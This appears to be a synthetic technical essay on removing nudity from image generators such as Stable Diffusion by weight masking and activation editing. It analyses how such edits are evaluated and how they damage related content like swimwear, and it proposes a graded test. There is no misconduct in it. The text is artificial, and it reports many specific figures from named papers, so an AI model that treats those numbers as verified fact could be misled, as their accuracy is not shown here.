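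FIA's mask reduced detections of armpits, bellies and feet from 381 to 10 (97%), and detections of the other five regions from 362 to 22 (94%). ConceptPrune reduced both groups by 80%. If the masks had mostly replaced nudity with swimwear, the first group should have fallen much less than the second. OrthoEraser's paper reports that detections in the first group fell from 342 to one, a belly. It seems likely that these edits often remove the person, change the framing or add a lot of clothing.

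This doesn't prove that the masks damage swimwear. Nude people have armpits, bellies and feet too, so these detections disappear whenever the generator replaces a nude with a landscape or a fully dressed person. A masked generator could also draw coats for the I2P prompts but still draw a bikini when the prompt asks for one. It would help to know how many of the unedited pictures showed only armpits, bellies or feet. If the masked generator covered those body parts as well, the mask would be removing more than nudity. The totals don't record which regions appeared together, so they can't be used to count these pictures.

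On Stable Diffusion 1.4, FIA greatly reduced the total number of detections, to 32, but detections of male genitalia rose from 7 to 8. That increase is too small to mean much, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 the count fell from 18 to 4. Still, the results for 1.4 show that the total can fall sharply without progress on a rare region. Buttocks and male genitalia made up only 5% of the original detections but nearly half of the remaining ones. The reduction in the total is therefore almost no help to an operator whose main concern is explicit male nudity.

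The detector's threshold can also make an edit look better than it is. Suppose NudeNet finds three exposed regions in a picture, with confidences of 0.9, 0.65 and 0.62. If the edited picture is slightly distorted, the confidences might fall to 0.8, 0.58 and 0.57. With a threshold of 0.6, the count drops from three to one even though all three regions are still exposed. Counts at several thresholds, or a sample of pictures checked by people, would make this error easier to notice.

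### What COCO scores can miss

To calculate FID, an image-recognition network first turns each picture into a list of numbers. For two sets of pictures with averages m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, which describe how the numbers vary together,

$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_1 - m_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term measures how far apart the averages are, and the second measures how much the spread differs. Both describe whole sets of pictures, so damage to a small group has little effect. Suppose 1% of the pictures show swimwear and a mask shifts one of the numbers by 10 in those pictures. The average shifts by only 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the first term. The same shift in every picture would add 100.

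The average CLIP score can also hide damage to a small share of pictures. FIA's loss of 0.16 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 could come from every picture matching its caption very slightly less well, or from 1% of pictures losing 16 points each while the rest are unaffected. Those 1% would then score about 15, which is so low that they would have little to do with their captions. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average doesn't rule it out.

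Another problem is that captions often don't mention clothes. If the caption is "people playing volleyball on a beach", a picture of players in T-shirts fits it as well as one of players in bikinis. A mask could replace all swimwear with T-shirts and barely lower either score.

Lu and colleagues found that fine-tuning doesn't change FID and the CLIP score in a consistent direction. Their method improved FID from 14.04 to 13.42 but lowered the CLIP score from 31.34 to 29.41. They consider the results acceptable if both scores stay "within a reasonable range", but they don't say what that range is. The scores are still useful for identifying a badly damaged model. When Lu and colleagues used UCE to remove 100 painters' styles, FID rose to 77.72 and the CLIP score fell to 19.17.

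The same paper includes a much better test of collateral damage for celebrities than for nudity. Lu and colleagues removed 100 celebrities and checked whether the model could still draw 100 others, including Bill Murray, who shares a first name with Bill Clinton, one of those removed. An incomplete version of their method reduced recognition of the removed celebrities to 0.08%, but recognition of the others also fell, from 93.88% to 32.16%. Testing only the removed celebrities would have missed this damage. For nudity, they checked preservation only on COCO. A comparable test would check whether the model could still draw things that resemble nudity but should be kept, such as swimwear, underwear and dance costumes.

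### OrthoEraser's FID of 1.15

Shi and colleagues report an FID of 1.15 for OrthoEraser and call it an order-of-magnitude improvement over the next-best figure in their table, 16.64. Whether the improvement is that large depends on which pictures each method was compared with.

FIA's and MACE's papers compare pictures with a reference set of real photographs, and the unedited model scores 14.04 because its pictures differ from those photographs. OrthoEraser's paper uses the unedited model's own pictures as the reference, so an edit that changes nothing scores zero. OrthoEraser's 1.15 therefore can't be compared with FIA's 14.02. FIA's score is almost the same as the unedited model's, but this doesn't prove that FIA changed very little, because two sets of pictures can differ from the photographs by the same amount and still differ greatly from each other.

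The FID scores in OrthoEraser's table also seem to be measured against the unedited model's pictures. All its figures for the competing methods exactly match those in SNCE's paper, including the misplaced row for Safe Latent Diffusion. SNCE's paper uses that reference and, like OrthoEraser's, gives no FID for the unedited model. As one would expect, the values differ from those in MACE's paper. For example, MACE scores 23.45 in SNCE's paper and 13.42 in its own.

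But the same kind of reference doesn't guarantee the same pictures. Shi and colleagues apparently didn't run the older methods again, so they compare a new measurement with borrowed ones. The choice of random noise could matter a great deal. If the original and edited models start from the same noise, a weak edit leaves most pictures nearly identical and FID stays close to zero. With different noise, even two copies of the same model produce different pictures, and FID is higher. The number of pictures also matters, because FID tends to be higher for small sets. He and colleagues used 3,000 pictures, although their table refers to COCO-30K. Shi and colleagues say they used COCO-30K. These differences, rather than OrthoEraser, could explain some of the gap.

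The choice of SNCE version also makes the gap slightly larger. SNCE's best FID was 15.85, with one feature removed, but Shi and colleagues list the version that removes 20 features, which scores 16.64. Their ablation study reports the same three results (17 detections, a CLIP score of 30.87 and an FID of 16.64) for removing the nudity features without protecting any others. That row is meant to show how much the protection adds, but its figures may be SNCE's.

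Some evidence still suggests that OrthoEraser changes ordinary pictures very little. Its CLIP score is 31.33, compared with 31.34 before the edit. Two other variants in the ablation study have FIDs of 23.95 and 25.86, so the measurement can produce large values when an edit does more damage. The nudity features that the method subtracts should also be mostly inactive for captions about buses and kitchens. A low FID on COCO is therefore plausible, but it doesn't show how well the method preserves bikinis, for which those features might well be active. Measuring the size of the advantage over SNCE would require running both methods on the same captions with the same noise.

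### How to read a results table

An operator who wants to choose a method from published results can check the following:

- Find out which model the researchers edited, whether they counted pictures or regions, and which threshold they used. If any of these differ between two papers, compare percentage reductions instead of totals, and treat even those as rough.
- Compare the rows for older methods with the tables in earlier papers. If they match to the last digit, the researchers probably copied them, and only the newly measured rows are likely to share the same settings.
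- Ignore small differences between low totals. A count of 32 could easily vary by about six through chance alone, so 32 and 37 are practically the same result, while 32 and 148 are not.
- Add up female breasts, buttocks and genitalia separately. In FIA's test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, this total fell from 320 to 21, which is a better measure of explicit nudity than the fall from 743 to 32.
- See whether the unedited model has an FID. If it does, the reference set probably consists of photographs, and the edited model's score should be close to the unedited model's. If it doesn't, the score should be close to zero.
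- Look for results on prompts that resemble the target but ask for something permitted. If the paper tests preservation only on COCO, its effect on swimwear is unknown, however good the scores are.
- Look at some of the pictures, especially when the count is close to zero, to make sure that the generator can still draw people.

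## What a nudity mask does to revealing clothing and other related images

A nudity mask can damage pictures of swimwear because ConceptPrune and FIA build it by comparing nude people with people in ordinary clothes. The comparison can pick out weights for bare skin as well as nudity, and a bikini picture probably relies on many of those weights.

### How the damage arises

The invented row of four weights from the earlier ConceptPrune example can also show what happens to pictures of bikinis. ConceptPrune removed only the second weight, −0.2. The unit feeding that weight had a norm of 11 for the nude pictures and 3 for the clothed ones, so the weight scored 2.2 and 0.6. Suppose the same unit has a norm of 9 for pictures of a person in a bikini, which gives the weight a score of 0.2 times 9, or 1.8. ConceptPrune removes the weight without calculating this score, because it doesn't use bikini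 prompts to select weights.

A weight's score is also the distance the output moves when that weight is set to zero, so the scores measure how much each kind of picture changes.

| Picture | Norm of the unit | Change in the output | Compared with the nude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | 11 | 2.2 | 100% |
| Bikini | 9 | 1.8 | 82% |
| Clothed | 3 | 0.6 | 27% |

If many weights in the mask behave like this one, the damage to an image should increase with the amount of visible skin. There would be almost no damage for a person in a winter coat, somewhat more for a sleeveless dress, and nearly as much for swimwear as for nudity.

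Viewers don't notice every small change in a layer's output, so a mask that changes bikini pictures 82% as much as nude ones could, in principle, stop the generator from drawing nudes and still let it draw acceptable bikinis. But the usual advice is to enlarge the mask until nudity disappears. By then, the change is large enough to spoil a nude picture, and a bikini picture that gets four-fifths of that change has little margin before it is spoiled too.

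A nudity mask may damage the garment less than the body. A unit that responds to fabric is less active in the nude picture than in the clothed one, so neither method will remove its weights. The word "bikini" also still reaches the U-Net through cross-attention. A masked generator might therefore draw the bikini but have trouble with the person wearing it. A test that only checks for a bikini would miss this problem.

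### Adding bikini prompts to the reference set

ConceptPrune would still remove the second weight if the reference prompts included bikinis, because the weight scores 2.2 for nudity and 1.8 for bikinis. Mixing bikini pictures with an equal number of clothed ones lowers the reference score to 1.3, because the norm per picture is then the square root of the average of 9 and 81, or 6.7. To keep the weight, the operator would have to add a margin, for example by removing a weight only if its target score is at least 1.5 times its bikini score. The second weight would then stay, because its nudity score is below the 2.7 needed for removal.

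FIA already has a margin, because it subtracts the standard deviation of the base pictures. The table shows FIA's score for the same weight at one step, with ten base pictures. The calculation leaves out the cosine and assumes that pictures of the same kind don't vary.

| Base pictures | Mean | Standard deviation | FIA's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clothed | 0.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 5 clothed, 5 bikini | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
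| 2 clothed, 8 bikini | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 10 bikini | 1.80 | 0 | 0.40 |

A mixture of clothed and bikini pictures can protect the weight better than bikini pictures alone, because the difference between the two kinds increases the standard deviation. FIA treats this as ordinary variation that nudity has to exceed. The weight's score is still positive in every row, but it has fallen by at least three-quarters, and the weight might no longer rank among the top 1%.

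FIA always selects the top 1% of weights, however, so other weights would take its place. This is what the operator wants if many weights respond much more to nudity than to bikinis, but if few do, the selection will include weights whose scores differ mostly by chance, and removing them could damage pictures unrelated to either concept.

Sparing the weight may also make the mask less effective at removing nudity. It was the only weight that ConceptPrune removed from the row, so if it were kept, the row would produce the same output for a nude prompt as before. If this happened in most rows, the generator would continue to draw nudes. Better reference prompts can help find weights that separate nudity from bikinis, but only if the generator has such weights.

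### What lies close to nudity

Most of the direct evidence on related concepts comes from methods other than masking. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. They wrote 400 prompts for the concept "sexual" and a counterpart for each that leaves the concept out, for example by replacing an artistic nude with "casual clothing". They generated four pictures for each prompt and each counterpart, using the same random seeds for both, and calculated how the pictures differed in the numerical representation of CLIP, the model behind the CLIP score. Then they sorted the differences into 16 clusters. The centre of each cluster is a "prototype", which represents one typical way sexual pictures differ from ordinary ones.

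To interpret the prototypes, they looked up the words closest to each one.

| Group | Prototypes | Some of the closest words |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit female nudity | 4 | nude, topless, bathing |
| Lingerie and swimwear | 3 | lingerie, corset, bikini |
| Men | 2 | shirtless, wrestlers, bearded |
| Art and stylized pictures | 4 | sculpted, gothic, photography |
| Other | 3 | pinup, curves, portrait |

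Only a quarter of the prototypes belong to the group for explicit nudity. Underwear, swimwear, bare-chested men and sculpture all have prototypes of their own. Dresses don't appear among the closest words, and the only medical word is "anesthesia", in a prototype that the researchers regard as noise. This is weak evidence that dresses and medical pictures are far from the prototypes, because the list contains only four words per prototype.

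These results call for some caution because "sexual" is a broader concept than nudity, and some of the 400 prompts may have asked for lingerie, which would explain the lingerie prototype. The similarities are also low, at 0.23 or less. But the comparison resembles the one behind a nudity mask, since both contrast a nude person with someone in ordinary clothes. The prototypes for "shocking" include one close to "sunbathing" and the names of beach destinations, which the paper describes as revealing beachwear, so swimwear can evidently become part of a concept that few people would connect with it.

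Cai and colleagues' method finds the prototype closest to the prompt and, if the two are close enough, steers the generator away from that prototype while it makes the picture. A prompt for a swimwear catalogue could easily match the swimwear prototype. Cai and colleagues published no separate score for swimwear, so it is unclear how often this happens.

Their comparison does include a mask, ConceptPrune, which has an FID of 45.0, about the same as their own method's 45.1 and higher than ESD's 33.3. They give no FID for the unedited model, so they probably measured FID against that model's pictures. If so, ConceptPrune changed the test pictures considerably more than ESD did, but we can't tell from the score whether people or swimwear changed most.

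*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a search for the best concept to replace an erased one. "Nudity" was closely related to "breasts" and "genitalia", as expected, but the search also passed through "Model", "Drawing" and "Toy", which all correlate highly with "nudity". "Model" and "Drawing" matter most to an operator because they suggest that fashion photography and figure drawing need testing as well as swimwear.

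### How much close neighbours lose

Erasing nudity from an image generator does not always damage closely related concepts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SELECT*, measured the damage for ten other concepts, including cats, corgis, the Eiffel Tower and knives. They used an erasure method that redirects the target to an "anchor", a concept that the generator should draw instead. They changed only the anchor and measured how much the generator's response fell for the target, for close neighbours and for unrelated concepts.

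| Anchor | Target | Close neighbours | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same thing, such as "kitten" for a cat | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Something that looks similar | 10.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| A general word or an empty prompt | 12.9% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| A sibling, such as "wolf" for a cat | 15.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Something unrelated | 25.3% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Related concepts lost six to ten times as much as unrelated ones with every kind of anchor. Testing only on unrelated pictures would therefore have missed most of the damage.

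These small percentages probably understate the loss, because the response appears to be CLIP similarity, which stays well above zero even when the object has disappeared. In another test in the same paper, the CLIP score for cats fell by 24%, from 27.7 to 21.0, while a classifier's recognition of cats fell from 100% to 0%. Comparing the neighbours' loss with the target's is more useful. The neighbours lost 15% to 33% as much as the target, and the ratio was lowest for siblings and highest for near-synonyms.

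None of the ten targets is nudity, and the method isn't a mask. Masks have no anchor, so it is hard to say which row a nudity mask would most resemble. The general pattern probably carries over, because masks also damage closely related concepts. The mask Chavhan and colleagues used to remove English springers removed some related dog breeds too. Images of nudity and bikinis may have even more in common than images of two dog breeds.

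Zhang and colleagues also show that erasing a concept can leave its close neighbours intact. They erased cats with SPEED, a closed-form edit, using "dog" as the anchor and listing raccoons, lions, tigers, bears and wolves as animals to preserve. The classifier then found no cats, but it still recognized 99.6% of the neighbouring animals. The test seems to have used the same animals as the list, so the result may be worse for neighbours that the operator does not list.

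*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces SEE, a benchmark for this kind of damage, and criticizes earlier tests for checking only the erased concept, for instance by asking for cars after erasing "car". SEE covers objects and the attributes that a recognition model can check automatically, such as size, colour and material. It doesn't cover nudity, but its approach could be adapted to people by treating the garment and the amount of skin it leaves bare as attributes.

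### Pictures of women

A nudity mask could also change how often, or how well, the generator draws women. In Zhang and colleagues' test of unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, NudeNet marked 273 exposed female breasts and 24 male ones, so most of the nudity it found was female. If the word "naked" makes the generator draw women more often, comparing "a naked person" with "a person" will partly compare women with men.

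Suppose a unit has the value 10 in every picture of a woman, dressed or not, and 0 in every picture of a man. If 80% of the nude pictures and 50% of the reference pictures show women, the norms per picture are 8.9 and 7.1. The unit passes ConceptPrune's comparison, even though it doesn't respond to nudity. FIA would probably spare it, because for a weight of 1, again leaving out the cosine, the means are 8 and 5 and the standard deviation is 5, so the score is zero. With either method, the operator can avoid the problem by naming the person's sex in both prompts, as He and colleagues did.

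This example is invented, but two findings are reasons to take it seriously. Chavhan and colleagues switched the gender of people in pictures by pruning weights, so some of the generator's weights affect whether it draws a woman or a man. Cai and colleagues found that two of their 16 prototypes for "sexual" are closest to a woman's first name. One of the two is also close to an actress's name, and they attribute this to bias in the training data. This association comes from CLIP, and the U-Net may not have it, but an operator could easily check. If the masked model draws fewer women than before for prompts such as "a doctor" or "a person on a beach", or distorts women more often than men when both wear winter coats, the mask has removed more than nudity.

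### When sparing revealing clothing leaves nudity in place

The opposite failure is an edit that keeps swimwear because it hardly removes anything. When Zhang and colleagues redirected cats to a general anchor, the classifier recognized 99.8% of the neighbouring animals but also still recognized 92% of the cats. In their comparison of anchors, the ones closest to the target caused the least damage and also removed the least.

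Nudity could be harder than cats in this respect. If the operator keeps every weight that a bikini picture needs, the generator can still draw the body, the pose and nearly all of the skin. The mask can then remove only the ability to draw the small area that the bikini would cover, and the generator might fill in that area from whatever it can still draw, including skin.

The rest of the prompt may also help bring nudity back. Zhang and colleagues give the example of blood, where a prompt with words such as "red", "wound" and "stain" could still produce something like blood stains after the concept was removed. They therefore use a language model to calculate how probable the words that people associate with the target are after each possible anchor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average probability of these words is 0.020 after "nudity", 0.015 after "bikini" and 0.002 after "gardener".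 The ratios to nudity are then 0.75 for "bikini" and 0.1 for "gardener", so the method would favor "gardener". A bikini probably shares many associations with nudity, such as beaches, skin and sunbathing, which would make it a natural substitute but also a risky one.

Making an edit stronger involves another trade-off. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* reports 1,234 exposed body regions before the edit, 224 after a mild version and 180 after a strong one. The strong version removed 44 more detections, but its FID on ordinary scenes was slightly worse, at 29.64 compared with 27.33 for the mild version. The test doesn't show how many of those 44 regions would also be bare on someone wearing a bikini.

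### Where to draw the line

Researchers disagree about what should replace nudity. *All but One* (2023) uses revealing clothing, fine-tuning the generator to steer pictures towards "bikini" and "pants" and away from "sexual". If the edit works as intended, a prompt for a nude produces someone in swimwear, which is close to ideal for the operator with the two beach pictures.

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues replace nudity with people whose clothes cover nearly the whole body, such as a firefighter in full gear or a beekeeper in a protective suit. For the main test, they chose a gardener in overalls and long sleeves and a gardener planting flowers. They rejected "a person wearing clothes" because they think it doesn't neutralize nudity well enough. The table compares three of their edits with SPEED on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The second column shows the number of armpits, bellies and feet, and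 the third shows the number of female breasts, buttocks and genitalia.

| Replacement for nudity | Regions a bikini leaves bare | Explicit regions | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 311 | 312 | No figure |
| An empty prompt | 129 | 136 | 40.85 |
| A person wearing clothes | 33 | 42 | 25.77 |
| Gardeners | 6 | 8 | 31.55 |

Using the gardeners removed the most nudity, but it removed bare armpits, bellies and feet just as thoroughly. It also gave a lower CLIP score on COCO than using the ordinary clothed person, 28.26 compared with 30.30. These results suit an operator who wants everyone fully dressed. The ordinary clothed person may be the better choice for an operator who wants to keep swimwear, although neither result shows what happens when the prompt asks for a bikini.

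*GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) removes related concepts on purpose. It edits the prompt and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It connects words whose vectors in the text encoder are similar, selects up to eight words with the strongest connections to the target, and deletes any word in the prompt that is too close to this group. If it deletes "bikini" from the prompt "a woman in a bikini on a beach", the woman's clothes depend on the generator's defaults.

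For nudity, violence and monsters, Han and colleagues show pictures in which related concepts disappear along with the target. They see this as a strength, since such concepts can take many forms, but they don't give numbers for concepts related to nudity. They also emphasize how well GrOCE preserves other concepts, with an FID of 0 for Mickey Mouse after the removal of Snoopy. This score follows from the method, because a prompt that loses no words produces exactly the same picture. A prompt for swimwear would likewise either stay unchanged or lose the word for the garment.

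The right approach depends on the use. A shop that sells swimwear needs the line drawn in *All but One*, while a drawing app for children might prefer the gardeners. An art school would want to keep statues and figure drawings, which show nudity but usually aren't sexual. It might not mind losing lingerie advertising, which is often sexual even without nudity. A medical publisher may need pictures of bare skin and even of genitals. A mask saved in the model's weights sets the same line for all of these users. The operator should decide which pictures must survive before choosing the reference prompts, because building a mask from "naked" and "a person" doesn't control which related pictures survive.

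### A test with graded prompts

The operator can measure the damage with prompts that are identical except for the clothes. For example, each prompt could describe an adult woman or an adult man in one of five settings, wearing one of the following:

| Clothing in the prompt | What it would mean if the masked model did worse than the original |
|---|---|
| Winter coat | The mask damages people in general |
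| T-shirt and jeans | The damage reaches bare arms or ordinary clothes |
| Low-cut dress or open shirt | The damage begins with a moderate amount of skin |
| Bikini or swimming trunks | The mask removes swimwear along with nudity |
| Underwear | The mask removes underwear along with nudity |
| None | The mask removes nudity, as it should, if the person is intact |

With 20 random seeds for each prompt, this makes 1,200 pictures per model. Cai and colleagues report that ConceptPrune takes 1.4 seconds to generate, apparently per picture, so a full run would take about half an hour on similar hardware.

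Each picture needs separate scores for the garment, explicit regions and the person. The garment score records whether the person is wearing the garment named in the prompt. NudeNet can help because it recognizes covered body parts as well as exposed ones. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), the paper that introduced ESD, mentions 16 classes of both kinds but uses only nine exposed ones for its results. But a bikini and a T-shirt both cover the chest, so the test also needs a clothing classifier or a human reviewer to tell them apart.

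The score for explicit regions should count only female breasts, buttocks and genitals, not regions that swimwear leaves bare. The score for the person should record whether the picture shows a recognizable adult with a normal face and body. A bikini picture passes if it shows the bikini, exposes no explicit region and has a person who meets that standard. For the prompts without clothes, any garment can take the place of the bikini.

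The operator must also run the test on the unedited model, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 sometimes draw distorted people without any mask, and NudeNet sometimes makes mistakes. Both models should start from the same random noise for each prompt, so that the operator can compare the pictures in pairs, which can make the result more precise for the same number of pictures. Suppose 160 of 200 swimwear pictures pass with the unedited model and 120 pass with the masked model, a loss of 20 percentage points. If 50 pictures changed from a pass to a fail and 10 changed the other way, the standard error of the loss is about 3.6 points. With different noise for the two models, it would be about 4.5 points.

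Comparing two masks is harder, because a weak mask always preserves more swimwear than a strong one. Zhang and colleagues offer a useful solution in a score that they call BCTS:

$$\text{BCTS} = \min\left(\frac{S}{\tau},\ 1\right)(1 - D)$$

S is the share of the target removed, τ is the share the operator considers sufficient, and D is the damage to other concepts. Once S reaches τ, removing more doesn't improve the score. With τ at 95%, a mask that removes 99% of nudity and half of the swimwear scores 0.5, while one that removes 95% of nudity and a fifth of the swimwear scores 0.8. A mask that removes only 19% of nudity scores 0.2, even if it leaves all swimwear intact. In their test on objects, Zhang and colleagues set τ at 80% of the best removal among the edits they compared. For nudity, this would set too low a standard whenever all the edits were weak, so the operator should choose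 τ independently of the results.

Running the same test with an equally large mask for an unrelated concept, such as golf balls, also helps identify the cause of the damage. If that mask damages swimwear just as much, the problem is the number of weights removed, and a smaller mask might solve it. If only the nudity mask damages swimwear, the problem is which weights were removed, and the operator can add bikinis to the reference prompts and repeat the test.

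## Keeping the units that concepts share

Better reference prompts limit the damage by changing which weights a mask selects. A method can also select the weights as before and then spare those that other concepts use. FIA does this by counting how many masks contain each weight. OrthoEraser works with directions in activation space, so it can remove part of a direction and keep the rest.

### FIA's counting rule

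When an operator wants to remove several concepts, FIA first makes a separate mask for each one. Deng and colleagues found that zeroing every weight that appears in any of the masks severely harms the pictures, which they attribute to the loss of a small group of weights that appear in most of the masks. FIA keeps these weights, which the researchers call concept-agnostic neurons because they think the weights help to form pictures in general.

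Let C be the number of targets and s the number of masks that contain a given weight. FIA keeps the weight if

$$s \ge \lceil \alpha C \rceil$$

where α is a share between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses, and the brackets mean rounding up. It removes the weight if s is at least 1 but below this threshold. With ten targets and α at 0.6, the threshold is six. FIA then removes a weight that appears only in the masks for golf balls and churches. It keeps a weight that appears in seven masks, even if that weight ranks first for golf balls.

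Deng and colleagues tested the rule by removing ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at once. The ten masks contain 207,571 different weights. The unedited model has a CLIP score of 31.42 on COCO captions.

| Setting | Weights kept | Erased objects still recognized | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every selected weight | 0 | 1.6% | 28.32 |
| α = 0.8 | 127 | 1.7% | 29.12 |
| α = 0.6 | 1,348 | 1.9% | 29.46 |
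| α = 0.4 | 6,014 | 5.2% | 29.78 |

At an α of 0.6, the rule recovers 1.14 of the 3.10 points lost with the full mask, while recognition of the erased objects hardly rises. The remaining loss, nearly two-thirds of the total, must come from weights that appear in five masks or fewer. Even at an α of 0.4, where removal is noticeably worse, the rule recovers less than half of the loss.

Keeping just 127 weights raises the CLIP score by 0.80. Per weight, they affect the score several hundred times as much as the other weights in the combined mask. This fits the idea that they contribute to image generation in general, but they may instead be large weights, which tend to appear in many masks and do more damage when removed. An operator could test this by keeping the 127 largest weights in the combined mask, regardless of how many masks contain them. If the CLIP score rose just as much, counting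 the masks that contain each weight would be an indirect way of finding large weights.

Recognition was also 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points higher at 0.4 than at 0.6 for all ten objects, from fish to churches, which is a strangely narrow range. The extra 4,666 weights that FIA keeps at 0.4 may help the generator draw any foreground object. If so, concepts share these weights, but keeping them still brings back what the operator wants to remove.

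### Targets that resemble each other

Six of these ten objects have so little in common that a weight selected for all six is probably a general one. When the targets are similar, a weight could also be selected many times because it encodes something they share. In the same paper, Deng and colleagues needed an α of at least 0.8 to remove the styles of five painters. At 0.8, FIA keeps only weights that appear in four or five masks, while at 0.6 it would also keep weights that appear in three. Some of those may well be weights for brushwork or for paintings in general, and a generator that keeps them can still imitate the painters.

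This problem could be worse for nudity. Deng and colleagues list two target words for explicit content, "naked" and "sexual", and recommend an α of 0.6. Two times 0.6 is 1.2, which rounds up to 2, so FIA keeps every weight that appears in both masks. Both words presumably make the generator draw bare bodies, so these shared weights could be the ones that draw nudity.

Suppose the masks for "naked" and "sexual" each contain 1,000 weights and have 700 in common. If the operator enters both words, FIA keeps the 700 common weights and removes from the model only the 300 that are unique to each mask. The operator added "sexual" to make the removal more thorough, but the model now keeps 70% of the weights that it would have lost with "naked" alone. If the two masks were identical, FIA would remove nothing.

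With a single target, the formula always gives this result, because any α between 0 and 1 sets the threshold to 1 and every weight in the mask meets it.

| Number of targets | Threshold at α = 0.6 | Weights that FIA removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 2 | Those in exactly one mask |
| 3 | 2 | Those in exactly one mask |
| 5 | 3 | Those in one or two masks |
| 10 | 6 | Those in one to five masks |

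This is a reading of the printed formula, and the program may work differently. Deng and colleagues write that a single word, "naked" or "sexual", is enough for highly effective unlearning, which would be impossible with an empty mask. Their program presumably skips the rule when there is only one target, although the recommended α for explicit content would then have no effect. The paper doesn't mention an exception for two targets. An operator with only one or two targets can check how the program handles them by reading the linked code or counting the zeros in the edited matrices.

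A long list doesn't solve the problem if many of its entries mean nearly the same thing. If an operator lists four painters and six words for nudity, the threshold is six, and FIA keeps any weight selected for all six nudity words. A simple remedy is to merge the masks for related words before counting. The six words then count as one of five targets, and FIA keeps a weight they share only if it is also selected for at least two painters.

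### Why the count doesn't protect swimwear

FIA counts only the concepts that the operator wants to remove. If nudity is the only one of these targets that selects a weight, the count is 1 and FIA removes the weight, no matter how much pictures of bikinis depend on it.

Adding "bikini" to the list of targets wouldn't solve this. FIA would keep the weights that "naked" and "bikini" share, but it would also remove those that appear only in the bikini mask, some of which might help generate the garment. The operator would need a separate list of concepts to keep, whose masks are used only to spare weights. This would be easy to add, but as with better reference prompts, FIA may then remove too few weights to erase nudity.

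### How OrthoEraser chooses what to protect

For OrthoEraser, Shi and colleagues first choose a layer. The layer appears to be in the text encoder, since the choice depends on attention between the words of a prompt. For each layer, they measure the attention between a sensitive word and the noun it describes, such as "naked" and "woman". They then subtract a measure of how much attention elsewhere in the prompt changes when a harmless version of the prompt replaces the sensitive one. The result is highest at layer 10.

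On I2P, editing layer 10 left five NudeNet detections out of 646, compared with 17 at layer 9 and 24 at layer 3. Layer 9 has almost the same attention score as layer 10, so the score doesn't explain the difference between them. The layer 9 figure may not be a new measurement, because it matches SNCE's result with 20 features, and SNCE edits the ninth block.

Shi and colleagues then look for the nudity features in a sparse autoencoder. They use SNCE's score but rank features by how much it differs between sensitive and harmless prompts. A nudity feature can therefore be somewhat active for harmless prompts too, which SNCE doesn't allow.

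To find the features that need protection, the method temporarily subtracts all the nudity features from the activation and runs the encoder again. It then measures how much the strength of every other feature changes, averaged over many sensitive prompts. The features that change most are called "coupled", and their decoder directions define a protected subspace.

The final edit leaves this subspace alone. If d is the sum of the active nudity features, each with its current strength, and P is the projection onto the protected subspace, OrthoEraser computes

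$$d^* = (I - P)\,d, \qquad \tilde{h} = h - \lambda d^*$$

P projects d onto the protected subspace, so d* is the part of d at right angles to that subspace. Shi and colleagues prove that, of all the vectors that leave the protected directions unchanged, d* is the closest to d.

### How much remains to be removed

Suppose the sensitive direction is (0.8, 0.6), with length 1, and the only protected direction is (1, 0). The part of the sensitive direction that lies along the protected one is (0.8, 0). OrthoEraser keeps this part and removes only the remainder, (0, 0.6), which accounts for 36% of the sensitive direction's squared length.

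In general, this share is 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the two directions. The closer the two concepts are, the less of the sensitive one an edit can remove without changing the protected one. The last column shows the λ that would reduce the activation's component along the sensitive direction to zero, if the activation lies entirely along that direction.

| Cosine | Share that the edit can remove | λ needed |
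|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 50 |

Shi and colleagues set λ to 3. At smaller values, the generator still produced some sensitive content, and at larger values, the pictures began to drift from their original content. This is what one would expect if the cosine were around 0.8, although there could be other reasons.

A larger λ also changes the activation more. In the example, a λ of 3 changes it by (0, 1.8), whereas subtracting the whole sensitive direction would change it by a vector of length 1. The protected feature is unaffected, but harmless features outside the protected subspace may change more than they would without the protection, so it is very important to choose the right features to protect.

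A small remainder isn't necessarily a failure. If the protected direction represents bare skin, then the remainder (0, 0.6) represents whatever distinguishes nudity from bare skin in general, which is what the operator with the two beach pictures wants to remove. But if the generator relies mostly on the protected part, rather than this remainder, to produce a nude instead of a bikini, nudity will survive the edit.

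OrthoEraser also may not choose the right features for this purpose, because it looks for coupled features only in sensitive prompts. A feature for the bikini itself is probably inactive when the prompt is about a naked woman, so it has no strength to lose and will rarely be among the features that change most. A feature for bare skin is more likely to qualify, but generating nudity also depends on it. Shi and colleagues count every feature as harmless unless it ranks among the top nudity features, so the protected set could include a nudity feature that just missed the cutoff.

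The operator could choose the protected features by hand, starting with those active for bikinis. This wouldn't guarantee good swimwear pictures, because the proof covers only one layer and the later layers are nonlinear. For this reason, Shi and colleagues call their projection a first-order approximation.

### What OrthoEraser achieves

The five remaining detections on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are three female breasts, one instance of female genitalia and one belly. Shi and colleagues also confirmed that the selected features are related to nudity. Suppressing an equal number of random features left 598 detections, and amplifying the selected features raised the total to 691. The success rate of prompts designed to get around such edits fell to 2.7% for Ring-A-Bell and 34.6% for P4D, both lower than with SNCE.

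These results show that OrthoEraser removes nudity well. They say less about the protection, which Shi and colleagues tested by changing what they subtract.

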